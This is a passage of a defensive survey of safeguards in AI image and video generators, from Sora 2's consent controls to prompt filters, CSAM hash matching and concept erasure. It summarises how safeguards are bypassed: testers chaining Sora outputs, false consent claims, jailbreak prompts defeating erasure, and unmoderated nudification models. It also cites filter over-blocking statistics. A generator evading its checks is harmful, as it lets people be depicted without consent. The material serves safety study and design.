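OpenAI first let people into the Sora 2 app by invitation. Invitations limit how many people can exploit a weakness before the host finds and fixes it. The host learns almost nothing about users from their invitations, since they may have got them from strangers.

A small release can miss rare kinds of abuse. If one user in 10,000 would attempt a particular kind, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10% chance of including any of them. A host therefore cannot conclude much from a first week without abuse, and it needs to watch for new problems each time it admits more people.

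OpenAI also withheld features, refusing all video uploads and restricting uploads of photos of realistic people. The video restriction was more reliable because software can recognise a video file without judging what it shows. The photo restriction needed a check that could tell a photograph of a person from something like a painting or a shop mannequin, and such a check makes mistakes.

By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed the photo restriction. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes a feature for making videos from photos of family and friends. Users had to attest that they had the right to upload the photo and that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied stricter checks to these videos than to those made with its opt-in likeness feature, and even stricter ones when a photo included children or people who looked young.

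By March, a user who wanted a fake arrest video of a local councillor could get past the upload restriction by falsely claiming to have consent, and the later checks then had to recognise the video as harmful. The relaxed restriction also let a grandparent animate a family photo, which the launch rules had prevented. OpenAI's March post gives no test results from which to judge whether the stricter checks made up for relaxing the restriction.

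### Consent as a permission

Sora's opt-in likeness feature, which OpenAI first called cameo and later renamed characters, took a much better approach to consent than trying to judge it from the picture. Account holders gave others permission to use their likeness, and the service could look up that permission.

A person who wanted to appear in videos let the app capture their appearance and voice to create a character, then decided who else could use it. When someone asked for a video with that character, the service only had to check for the owner's permission to decide whether they could use it. The video still went through the usual content checks and some extra ones for characters.

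The owner could see every video that included the character, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete or report any of them. The owner could also revoke access to the character at any time, and blocking an account stopped its holder from using the character. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures unless they had joined through this feature.

Enrolment is the first weak point, because if someone can register another person's face as their own, later permissions don't protect that person. OpenAI says it had guardrails to ensure that people consented to the use of their captured likeness, but it did not explain in its March post how they worked. A host might ask for unpredictable movements or spoken words during the recording. These are harder to fake with an old video, but a good enough generator might be able to produce them too.

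People who let others use their face may still object to some scenes. A woman might let a friend put her in a skiing video but be horrified by one that shows her drunk at work. OpenAI offered people a stricter setting for their likeness that limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. This reintroduces some guesswork, because a model has to decide what counts as embarrassing.

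Withdrawal lets the owner stop new videos and delete existing ones from the service, but the owner cannot delete a copy that someone has already downloaded.

The feature gives the least help to people who never joined. They have no character, so they can't refuse permission or inspect a list of videos. Once OpenAI accepted photos of other people, a user could upload a picture of a colleague who had never heard of Sora. The colleague's protection depended on the user's honesty and the content checks.

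Without those checks, a user's promise that they have consent gives very little protection. At most, it gives the host a false statement to hold against the user later. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on ten popular "nudification" websites, which alter photos to remove people's clothes. The researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis tested the sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman and found that the only safeguard was a box users ticked to confirm they had consent. Eight of the ten sites removed clothing, and six undressed the woman completely for free.

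### When another company builds on the model

Many people use an image model through another company's product. Suppose a greeting-card company adds a picture generator to its website and sends each request to the host through the API. The host knows the card company's name and payment details, but only the card company can know that a request comes from a 14-year-old whose last three requests were refused by the company's filter.

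The customer therefore has to run some of the controls described above, including its own logins, age checks and rate limits. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with child abuse laws. It recommends that developers link every upload to a user, and that they consider rate limits and account controls for products that generate or edit images.

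The host can keep the content checks because every request still passes through its servers. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the company filters all prompts and generated pictures. Customers can choose between the standard filter, which limits some material unsuitable for children, and a less restrictive one, but the guide lists no setting that turns filtering off.

For Sora 2, OpenAI said it scanned all inputs and outputs for CSAM, including those of API and enterprise customers, "unless customers meet strict criteria for removal." The system card does not list the criteria, though one guess is that a customer with equally good scanning of its own might qualify. In principle, the exception allows OpenAI to stop scanning a business customer's inputs and outputs for the most serious category of content.

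Google Cloud lets customers set the thresholds of its Gemini filters for sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content, but they cannot configure the filters for CSAM and copyrighted material. The adjustable filters examine only the model's responses, so a customer that also wants to screen prompts needs another tool, such as a second Gemini model that judges each prompt against the customer's own policy. Google recommends combining several tools where it expects malicious use, and warns that this adds cost and delay.

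Google also lets customers decide whether people can appear in generated pictures. For its Imagen models, Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three options: allow everyone including minors, allow only adults (celebrities included), or allow no people or faces. A company that sells pictures of empty rooms could choose the last option and prevent misuse involving images of people without removing anything its users need.

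By default, Imagen 4's generation models allow depictions of people of all ages, while many of the others allow only adults. If a customer never chose a setting, switching models could therefore change whether its product depicts children.

Under Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, the video generator Veo rejects requests that depict children if the customer has not selected the "everyone" setting or if the customer's project is not on an allowlist of projects that Google has approved. On a literal reading, the customer needs both the setting and Google's approval. The approval requirement moves part of the decision from a classifier, which processes one request at a time, to someone at Google who can ask what the project is for.

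Bria, which sells image generation to businesses, leaves more decisions about moderation to the customer. It promises "zero-risk AI implementation" in *Enterprise-Grade Safety and Transparency by Design*, but its prompt and image moderation are both opt-in. The prompt check compares prompts with a list of blocked terms and uses no AI. The image check covers both uploads and generated images. Bria may have made the image check optional because its categories include swimwear, alcohol and gambling, which many businesses would have good reason to show.

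Bria relies more on its training data, which it says contains no public figures, nudity or violence. A prompt that names a politician goes through, but the model has not learned what the politician looks like. That protection is much weaker if a customer's users can upload a photo of the politician to edit.

| | The host fixes | The customer can adjust | The customer can add or leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
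| OpenAI, image API | Some filtering of every prompt and picture | Standard or less restrictive filtering | An identifier for each end user |
| Google Cloud, Gemini and Imagen | CSAM and copyright filters (Gemini) | Thresholds for other harms; whether people or children can appear (Imagen) | Separate screening of prompts |
| Bria | What the training data excludes | | Prompt blocklist; checks on uploads and results |

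OpenAI doesn't see the end user, and the identifier in the first row partly makes up for this. With each request, the customer can send a code that stands for one person, such as a hash of their email address, which is a string of characters computed from the address. The same address always gives the same string, so OpenAI can recognise requests from the same person without receiving the address.

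With the identifier, OpenAI can act against one abusive user of the greeting-card site instead of cutting off the whole company. But the identifier is optional, and a user who registers again with a new address gets a new one. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI therefore asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, which it cannot do itself. The guide currently describes blocking individual users over suspicious biology and chemistry requests, so it is not evidence that OpenAI blocks them over abusive pictures.

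A supplier can also add its own checks when its customer's are too weak. The model-sharing site Civitai once generated pictures on the servers of OctoML, a computing company. OctoML executives had said that some of the pictures could count as child pornography, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. After 404 Media's investigation, OctoML added its own image filter, and Civitai's generator began showing a notice when OctoML had blocked a picture.

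### Hugging Face and models that users supply

OpenAI, Google and Bria host models they chose themselves. Hugging Face instead lets its users publish models, as well as small web apps called Spaces that let anyone run a model from a browser. Its policy forbids sexual content without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. But the author of each Space writes the code that receives the prompt and returns the picture, so in practice the author decides whether to check either one.

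Few Spaces include their own safety checks. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks on 25 June 2026. They had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The method could miss safeguards outside a Space's own code, such as filtering by an outside company that handled its requests. It could also count filters that worked badly, since the researchers looked only for evidence that a filter existed.

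Missing checks would matter less if the models refused abusive requests. The researchers took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, and gave each a single, undisguised request to undress a woman in an AI-generated photo. Seven complied. The study describes a test of the models that power the Spaces, although some press accounts describe a test of nine Spaces. Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

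To find out what people ask for, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A second AI model classified them, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model classed 73% of the requests as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 650 requests, or 61% of the total) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of the people targeted in this way were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor.

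It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. People who want to remove a photo's background can use any mainstream service, but people whose requests those services refuse have to look elsewhere and may try every new Space that appears. Someone who received an error might also have reworded and resent the request, which would count twice. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The figure describes a week of traffic to a few unfamiliar apps, so it would be a mistake to apply it to Hugging Face as a whole. But even a much smaller share would be a serious problem for apps with no checks.

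Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the study on 30 July for the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). According to the letter, the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in safeguards among some developers but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan results across the platform. Hassan asked it to explain which duties belonged to Hugging Face, the author of the Space, the developer of the model and any outside provider. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner referred the findings to the European Commission and two national bodies.

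The company's technical objection has some force, because each Space runs its author's own code and there may be no single point where every prompt and picture passes in a standard form. But a platform can test an app before letting the public use it. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. AI Forensics ran it on Hugging Face Spaces and automatically found some that could. Such testing applies access control to apps instead of people. An author could still change the code after an app passes, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test. It would also have to decide what to do with a useful photo editor that fails.

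Deepfake models removed from one site can remain available on others. *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported nearly 35,000 downloadable tools for making deepfakes of identifiable people on a single platform. When Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A host that refuses to run such a model still removes the easiest way to use it, because a person with only a phone and a browser would then need either another host or the hardware and skill to run it at home.

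### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Identity checks require innocent people to hand over sensitive documents because others might misuse the service. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Image generation API not enabled on billing-enabled account*, one user complained that access to some models required submitting a government ID and face-scan videos through a third party. If someone steals those records, the user cannot change their face as they could a password.

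A host can reduce this problem by asking for identification only where the risk justifies it. Animating a stranger's photo perhaps should require it, but generating a picture of a teapot should not. OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep whatever access they already had. A host could also delete the document once it has recorded the result, so that anyone who later steals its records learns only that the user passed.

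The controls also exclude people with good reasons for using a feature. In *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a documentary company asked Google for permission to animate childhood photos of women in its film. The women are now mothers and grandmothers, but the rule on photos of children still applies. An allowlist is a reasonable solution because a person can review the whole project, but it is slow and probably suits established companies better than individuals.

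Identity checks allow less room for exceptions. In *Organization verification error*, a paying developer reported that OpenAI's image model remained unavailable after they submitted an Indian government ID. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result. It also rejects digital ID cards and IDs from unsupported countries, which will exclude some honest applicants. Barring overrides prevents fraudsters from talking support agents into exceptions, but it may also leave honest applicants with no one to ask for help.

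Finally, an account check identifies the person who opened the account, but that person may since have shared it or had it stolen. API accounts are especially vulnerable because a request needs only a key, a secret string that developers sometimes publish by accident with their code. OpenAI advises customers to revoke an exposed key promptly. Until they do, a rate limit restricts how much a thief can generate, and a sudden change in the number or type of requests may reveal the theft.

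A stolen account is most dangerous when the host has relaxed its later checks for customers it trusts. If every account went through the same CSAM scan, stealing a trusted account would not help a thief get past it. This is a good reason to make exceptions like the one in the Sora 2 card very rare.

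## Checks on the prompt and on uploaded files

Before it uses computing power to generate an image, a service can test the prompt and any uploaded files. Some tests check the input against a list, and others use a model to judge what the request means. For Images 2.5, OpenAI uses classifiers for uploaded images alongside the language-model checks and reasoning monitor described earlier. Many services also use older, simpler methods such as word lists.

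### Word blocklists

A blocklist check searches the text of a prompt for forbidden words or phrases and returns any it finds. It takes almost no time, staff can see exactly why it blocked a prompt, and they can add a name within minutes. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that the company kept blocklists for the first version of Sora in December 2024, building on its earlier work with the image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

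A list of blocked words ignores context. *PRIME Guardrails* gives the example of "shooting", which might be acceptable in a sports app but not in a news app. A list that included "handcuffs" would block the request for a fake arrest of the councillor, but it would also block requests from the crime novelist and from a magician who wants a poster. A list also misses synonyms, languages it doesn't cover, and descriptions that don't name their subject.

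A thorough keyword list can still catch many harmful prompts. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories of harm and tested several filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model with public weights. They made two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as risky if a detector flagged either one. Without a filter, an average of 79.0% of prompts counted as risky. A keyword list reduced this to 11.9%, and NSFW-T, a small text classifier, to 17.0%.

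The list let through far fewer prompts for company logos (2.3%, against 62.7% for the classifier) and cartoon characters (3.0% against 58.8%), probably because such prompts tend to contain a telltale name. The classifier was better with weapons and conflict. Zhang and colleagues wrote the list specially for this collection of prompts, because existing lists missed too much of it, and they did not report how many acceptable prompts their list would block. A list written before anyone has seen the prompts would probably perform worse.

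### Small text classifiers

A text classifier converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and returns a score for each category of harm. Some classifiers start from the numerical version of the prompt that the generator uses. A classifier can recognise a description of a violent scene even when none of its words are on a blocklist, and it is fast enough to run on every request.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model of this kind that developers can use for free. The model accepts text and images, scores 13 categories, and reports whether the text or the image triggered each one. However, it judges seven of the categories from text alone, including hate and sexual content involving minors, so a developer using it to screen uploads would get no hate warning about a photo of a racist banner. Its accuracy on text also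 varies a lot between categories. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured both kinds of error for three prompt filters. They used 2,216 harmful prompts from Zhang and colleagues' collection and 2,400 harmless ones they adapted from photo captions.

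| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| LatentGuard | 37.3% | 3.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 30.0% | 0.2% |

In the earlier example of a service with a million requests, of which 1,000 are violative, NSFW-T would catch about 716 violative requests but block about 156,000 acceptable ones, which no large service could tolerate. OpenAI's model would block about 2,100 acceptable requests and catch about 300 violative ones, leaving about 700 for later layers to catch. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's model because the harmful prompts include copyright and political cases, which its categories do not cover.

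These averages also hide large differences between users. Kim, Choi and Kim used a language model to translate the prompts into five English dialects. NSFW-T then blocked 43.8% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English and 32.4% of those in African American Vernacular English, but only 8.0% of those in Jamaican English. OpenAI's model instead caught fewer harmful prompts in dialect, with recall falling from 30.0% to 25.4% for Jamaican English. Random typing errors that altered the prompts by a similar amount did not have the same effects, so the filters were apparently reacting to the dialects and not just to unusual text.

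The remedy may require only a small amount of dialect training data. When the researchers retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on standard English alone, its false block rate for dialect prompts differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. However, the test prompts came from the same translation process as the training prompts, and no native speakers wrote or checked them, so the improvement might be smaller for real users.

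### Policy checks by a language model

A larger language model can read the request alongside the provider's written policy and return a decision, sometimes with reasons. OpenAI refers to "special-purpose safety prompts" in the Images 2.5 card, which suggests that it gives a language model written instructions instead of training a separate classifier for each category. The provider can then change a rule by editing the instructions. The model can also recognise a harmful scene described indirectly and consider the user's stated purpose for the picture.

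A language model cannot tell whether the user is being honest, and it takes more time and computing than a small classifier. Video services can hide the delay by running the language-model checks while the video is being made, as OpenAI did for the first Sora.

OpenAI reported that the Sora filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.2% and a precision of 88.8% on about 500 synthetic prompts. The precision depends on how many of those prompts were violative, which OpenAI did not publish. If half were, the filter wrongly flagged about 12% of the acceptable ones. With the same error rates, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct in a live service where one request in 1,000 was deceptive. The recall may also be optimistic, since the prompt layer in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 caught 77% of violative cases in instant mode when the prompts were deliberately difficult.

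A filter's test scores can also mislead if the test's labels are wrong. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a dataset for training language models as safety filters, includes examples of image prompts graded by severity. It labels a request for a photo of a 19th-century Japanese woman with black teeth "slightly unsafe". Blackening the teeth was an ordinary custom in Japan at the time, so a filter that scored well against this label would refuse a legitimate request, such as one from a history teacher.

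### Rewriting the prompt

A service can have a language model rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it, then send the new version to the generator. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3, which it added to ChatGPT in 2023. When a user asked for a picture, ChatGPT wrote a more detailed prompt for DALL·E 3, which improved the pictures and let OpenAI remove things it did not want drawn.

OpenAI used the same method in the first Sora. The language model removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in general terms. OpenAI added further rewrites for users who asked for the style of a living artist.

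Rewriting a prompt can let the service fulfil a request that it would otherwise block. Someone who asks for a trainer with a famous logo, for example, still gets a picture of a trainer. But users may not know that the service changed their request, and some of them had a good reason for the original wording. Rewriting also does little about uploaded files. Removing the councillor's name from the prompt does not help if the generator still receives his photo.

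OpenAI lists no separate layer for rewriting prompts in Images 2.5. The closest recent equivalent is thinking mode in Images 2.0, which OpenAI trained to turn requests that violate its policies into acceptable ones. The model that reasons about the request also rewrites it, so the service does not need a separate rewriter.

*PRIME Guardrails* proposes a more ambitious version, in which the service compares prompts about real people or events with fact-checked sources. If the service cannot verify a claim, it refuses or rewrites the prompt into something neutral and symbolic. For the councillor, it would find no report of an arrest and might draw an unidentifiable politician instead. The picture is harmful because the arrest didn't happen, and this check can detect that when the prompt and the photo give no sign of it. The check would struggle with real local events that no newspaper covered,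 and with satire, which nobody expects to be true. The paper offers only qualitative evidence that the method works.

### Matching uploads with known abuse images

Uploaded files need their own checks. For CSAM, the first is usually a comparison with images that investigators or child-safety staff have already identified. The service keeps a hash of each identified image, a short code that software calculates from the picture, so it does not need to keep copies of the images themselves.

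An ordinary file hash would be almost useless here, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Services therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. A simple version works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. Compare each square with the one to its right, and write 1 if the left square is brighter and 0 if it is not.
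3. Join the results. Each of the eight rows has eight comparisons, so the hash has 64 digits.

Shrinking a picture or saving it at lower quality hardly affects which areas are brighter than their neighbours, so most of the hash's digits stay the same. The service counts the digits that differ between the upload's hash and each hash in the database, and reports a match if the number is low enough. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes a similar comparison that returns every match along with its distance from the upload.

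A looser limit finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. If the digits were random, two unrelated 64-digit hashes would differ in ten places or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. An upload compared with a million known images would then have about a 1% chance of a false match. A large service needs a longer hash or a stricter limit, and a person to confirm matches before it accuses anyone.

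A perceptual hash records a picture's pattern of light and dark, not what the picture shows. A new photograph of abuse has a new pattern, so it matches nothing in the database, even if the database contains other images of the same child and room. Extensive changes to a known image can also alter its hash too much for it to match.

### Finding new abuse images

A service needs a classifier to find images that nobody has catalogued. OpenAI uses one from Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-protection technology, alongside hash matching, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. For the first Sora, OpenAI rejected confirmed hash matches and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

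On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier, free to organisations it has vetted. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in a test on user uploads, OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would be nearly twice as likely to be correct, and reviewers would look at far fewer innocent family photos. The article also reports that at fal, a company that hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material.

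Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They praise OpenAI for publishing the figures because other developers of such classifiers have not, which leaves no way to tell whether the alternatives are any better.

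Fewer than five classifiers for new abuse images are commercially available, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, and the services that disclose which one they use mostly name Thorn's or Google's. A weakness in one classifier can therefore affect many services, so an image that passes the check at one may well pass at others.

### Nudity, apparent age and faces

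Classifiers for nudity and apparent age are useful mainly in combination, because a request that involves both nudity and a child is very different from a picture of a child at a birthday party or a picture of a nude adult. For the first Sora, OpenAI refused to animate photos of people who appeared to be under 18 and applied stricter thresholds for sexual, violent and self-harm content to text requests that mentioned a minor.

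OpenAI tested its under-18 classifier on nearly 5,000 images. OpenAI's policy was to reject realistic images of children and allow drawn or animated ones, provided they were not sexual.

| Images | Number tested | Classified as a realistic child |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 (97.9%) |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 (2.6%) |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 (30.8%) |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 (0.7%) |

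Of the 366 wrong flags, 323 were fictitious children, so the classifier was much worse at telling a cartoon child from a real one than at telling a child from an adult. These errors probably affected illustrators and animators most. OpenAI also warned that such models can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, which would lead a service to refuse photos of adults from those groups more often.

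Face-checking software can detect that a picture contains a realistic face, or it can try to identify the person by comparing the face's measurements with those of known people. A list of celebrities and national politicians would let a service recognise a president, but not a local councillor whom nobody had added. A service could recognise everyone only by keeping a face database of the whole population, which would itself be a serious intrusion. To protect private people, the service therefore has to restrict all photos of realistic people, as Sora 2 did at launch, or look at what the user wants to do with the photo.

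### Judging the text and the image together

A user might upload either the councillor's photo or a drawing of a fictional politician, and ask the service either to improve the lighting or to add handcuffs and a police escort. Of the four possible requests, only adding the arrest to the councillor's photo violates the service's policy. If the service checks the text and image separately, and either check can block a request, it can stop that request only by also blocking the fictional politician's arrest or the lighting change to the councillor's photo.

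A service could add a rule that blocks an arrest scene only when the upload shows a real face. This would work for the councillor, but somebody would have to think of every harmful combination of photo and prompt in advance. A model that receives the photo and the prompt together can assess combinations that nobody listed. This is the purpose of the combined analysis that OpenAI describes for Images 2.5.

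Well before September 2026, OpenAI's language-model filters for the first Sora already checked uploads, prompts and outputs together to detect violations that arose only from the combination. Testers had also shown OpenAI that users could turn harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deceptive videos, and that the company needed stronger classifiers to prevent this.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well image-editing services carry out these checks in practice. They took 660 pictures, half of them safe and half unsafe, and paired each with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the quality, three asked the service to hide sensitive content, and three had a harmful purpose. They sent the resulting 5,940 requests to models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini.

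| Request | Refused by Gemini | Refused by GPT Image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Instruction to hide content, unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Neutral instruction, safe picture | 10.6% | 6.8% |

The instruction affected whether an edit was allowed far more than the picture did. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones. Gemini and GPT Image also refused requests to hide the harmful part of a picture almost as often as requests to improve the whole picture, although hiding it makes the picture less harmful. Of all the edits that Yang and colleagues considered benign, Gemini refused 14.0% and GPT Image 11.5%.

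Sexual content was an exception. Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to the safe pictures in that category but only 24.4% of edits to the unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because developers have worked on detecting nudity for much longer.

Yang and colleagues count refusing a neutral edit to an unsafe picture as a success, but this is debatable, since a newspaper might have good reason to brighten a photograph of a war. They tested complete services, so some of the refusals may have come from output checks or from the models themselves. Because each instruction had to suit all 660 pictures, the test contains nothing quite like the councillor case, in which the picture and the instruction are harmless separately but harmful together. The results are good evidence that these two services gave too little weight to pictures, but they do not show how well the combined analysis in Images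 2.5 works.

Judging the prompt and picture together should also reduce false blocks, since a harmless prompt can explain an alarming picture, but current safety models do this poorly. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested six of them on 428 harmless pairs of images and text in which one part might look unsafe on its own. The best model wrongly flagged 42.5% of the pairs, and Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78.3%. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer mistakes, but a provider that adds a combined check should measure its false blocks before relying on it.

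### Requests spread over several messages

People often edit a picture in stages, and a series of acceptable changes can produce a picture that breaks the rules. A user might ask for a councillor to stand outside a police station, and a few messages later ask for an officer on either side of him. The result could look like an arrest, but neither message mentions one, so a check that reads only the newest message would approve both.

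According to OpenAI, testers of the first Sora used the most worrying video they had managed to generate as the starting point for the next. In this way they obtained prohibited material that they could not get with a single prompt.

A check on an edit request needs to cover the earlier messages and the current picture as well as the new instruction. OpenAI's monitor for Images 2.5 examines all text and images that go into the image generator, which should include the current picture when a user asks to edit it. OpenAI does not specify how much of the earlier conversation the monitor receives.

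The service can also keep a short record instead of rereading every earlier prompt. *PRIME Guardrails* proposes storing earlier decisions, the reasons for refusals and any sudden rises in risk. The record takes little computation to use, but if the service blocked a user's first prompt by mistake, it could judge that user's later prompts too strictly.

This is harder when a company builds on the API, because it can send each edit as a new request, with the latest picture attached and none of the earlier messages. The host then has to judge the picture as a new upload, unless the company sends the history or runs its own check.

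### What the prompt leaves open

Even an input check that interpreted every prompt correctly would make mistakes, because the prompt does not fully determine the picture. "A woman on a beach at sunset" does not specify the woman's clothes, age or pose. The model fills in those details, which can vary between runs because each starts from different noise.

How often a prompt produces a risky picture also depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models the same sexually explicit prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, 97.6% of the prompts produced at least one risky picture in two attempts, compared with 20.8% for PixArt. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes research, reported by the BBC, in which ChatGPT produced violent and sexualised pictures from prompts that did not explicitly ask for them.

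Suppose a share p of the pictures a model would make from a prompt would violate the rules. The input check has to make one decision for all of them. If it allows the prompt, a share p of the results will violate the rules, and if it blocks the prompt, it also blocks the acceptable share, 1 − p. The check can avoid both errors only if p is 0 or 1.

The best it can do is choose the less costly error. If a missed violation costs M and a false block costs F, blocking is better when

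p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (M + F)

If a provider considers a missed violation 99 times as bad as a false block, it should block any prompt that would produce pictures that break its rules more than 1% of the time. For mild gore, it might consider a miss only twice as bad, in which case it should allow a prompt if up to a third of the resulting pictures would break the rules. The right decision can also change when the provider replaces the generator, even if the policy and the prompt stay the same, because the new model may fill in details the prompt leaves out differently from the old one.

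## Safeguards inside the model while it generates

Besides accepting or refusing a prompt, a host can change the picture while it forms, or stop the run if the unfinished picture seems to break the rules.

OpenAI describes no such safeguard for Images 2.5, so most of the public evidence comes from researchers who experimented on models with public weights.

### What training can remove

Developers can also make a model safer through training, before anyone uses it. This protection adds no work to each request, but it applies equally to a medical illustrator and a 14-year-old, and the developer must retrain the model to change it.

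The most direct method is to remove unwanted pictures from the training data. LAION-5B, a collection of about 5 billion captioned web images, contained hateful material and some child sexual abuse images, according to *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026). Cleaned versions came out later, but developers had already trained widely used models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, on earlier versions.

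Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how much filtering helps by training the same image model several times on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them meant to produce unsafe pictures. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated ones were too. Removing every training picture that their main classifier flagged as unsafe reduced this to 16.6%, with no measurable loss of quality. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of generated pictures were unsafe, whatever the share of unsafe training pictures.

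Even after removing every training picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the results were unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues think the model can combine things it learned from separate safe pictures into unsafe scenes. For example, a model trained on pictures of people, kitchen knives and red paint might be able to generate a stabbing without training on pictures of one. Filtering helped most with nudity and sexual content, and had no clear effect on hate or self-harm, which depend more on context.

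The benefit is also easy to lose. When the researchers trained the cleanest model further on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures, its unsafe share rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. A provider therefore needs to repeat its safety tests after every round of training, even when the new data is harmless.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) studied removing all pictures of children from the training data in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They concluded that current filtering methods give only limited protection when the model's weights are private and none when they are public. The filtering also made the models worse at drawing anything involving children, including images that users legitimately want.

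Retraining a large model is very expensive. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 used about 150,000 hours of processor time to train it on data without explicit images. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, proposed a much cheaper alternative called concept erasure, which edits a finished model. They kept one copy of the model unchanged and asked it to predict the noise in a half-formed picture, both with a word such as "nudity" and without it. The difference between the two predictions is the word's contribution. They then trained a second copy, when given the word, to predict

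ε(x) − η·[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where x is the half-formed picture, c is the concept, ε is the unchanged copy's prediction and η sets the strength of the erasure. The edited model therefore moves away from nudity when a prompt asks for it.

On 4,703 test prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from the original model, 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 134 from the edited model. Erasure also damaged pictures of other subjects. In a separate test, the researchers erased one type of object at a time from a set of ten. A classifier recognised 78.2% of the original model's pictures of the other nine types, but 63.2% after the edit. Raising the erasure strength, η, from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss in recognition of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

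Later researchers found similar side effects with other methods. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "cup" reduced accuracy on "wine glass" from more than 90% to less than 50% in every edited model tested. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) shows that some methods destroy what a model has learned about a subject, while others only steer the model away from it. Steering leaves the knowledge in the model, where it may be easier to bring back.

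Prompts written to defeat safeguards can circumvent Gandikota and colleagues' edit, although they wrote that nobody could do so, even with access to the weights. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, tested a model edited with the same method on such prompts, and it still produced nudity for 75% of the prompts in one set and 87% in another.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

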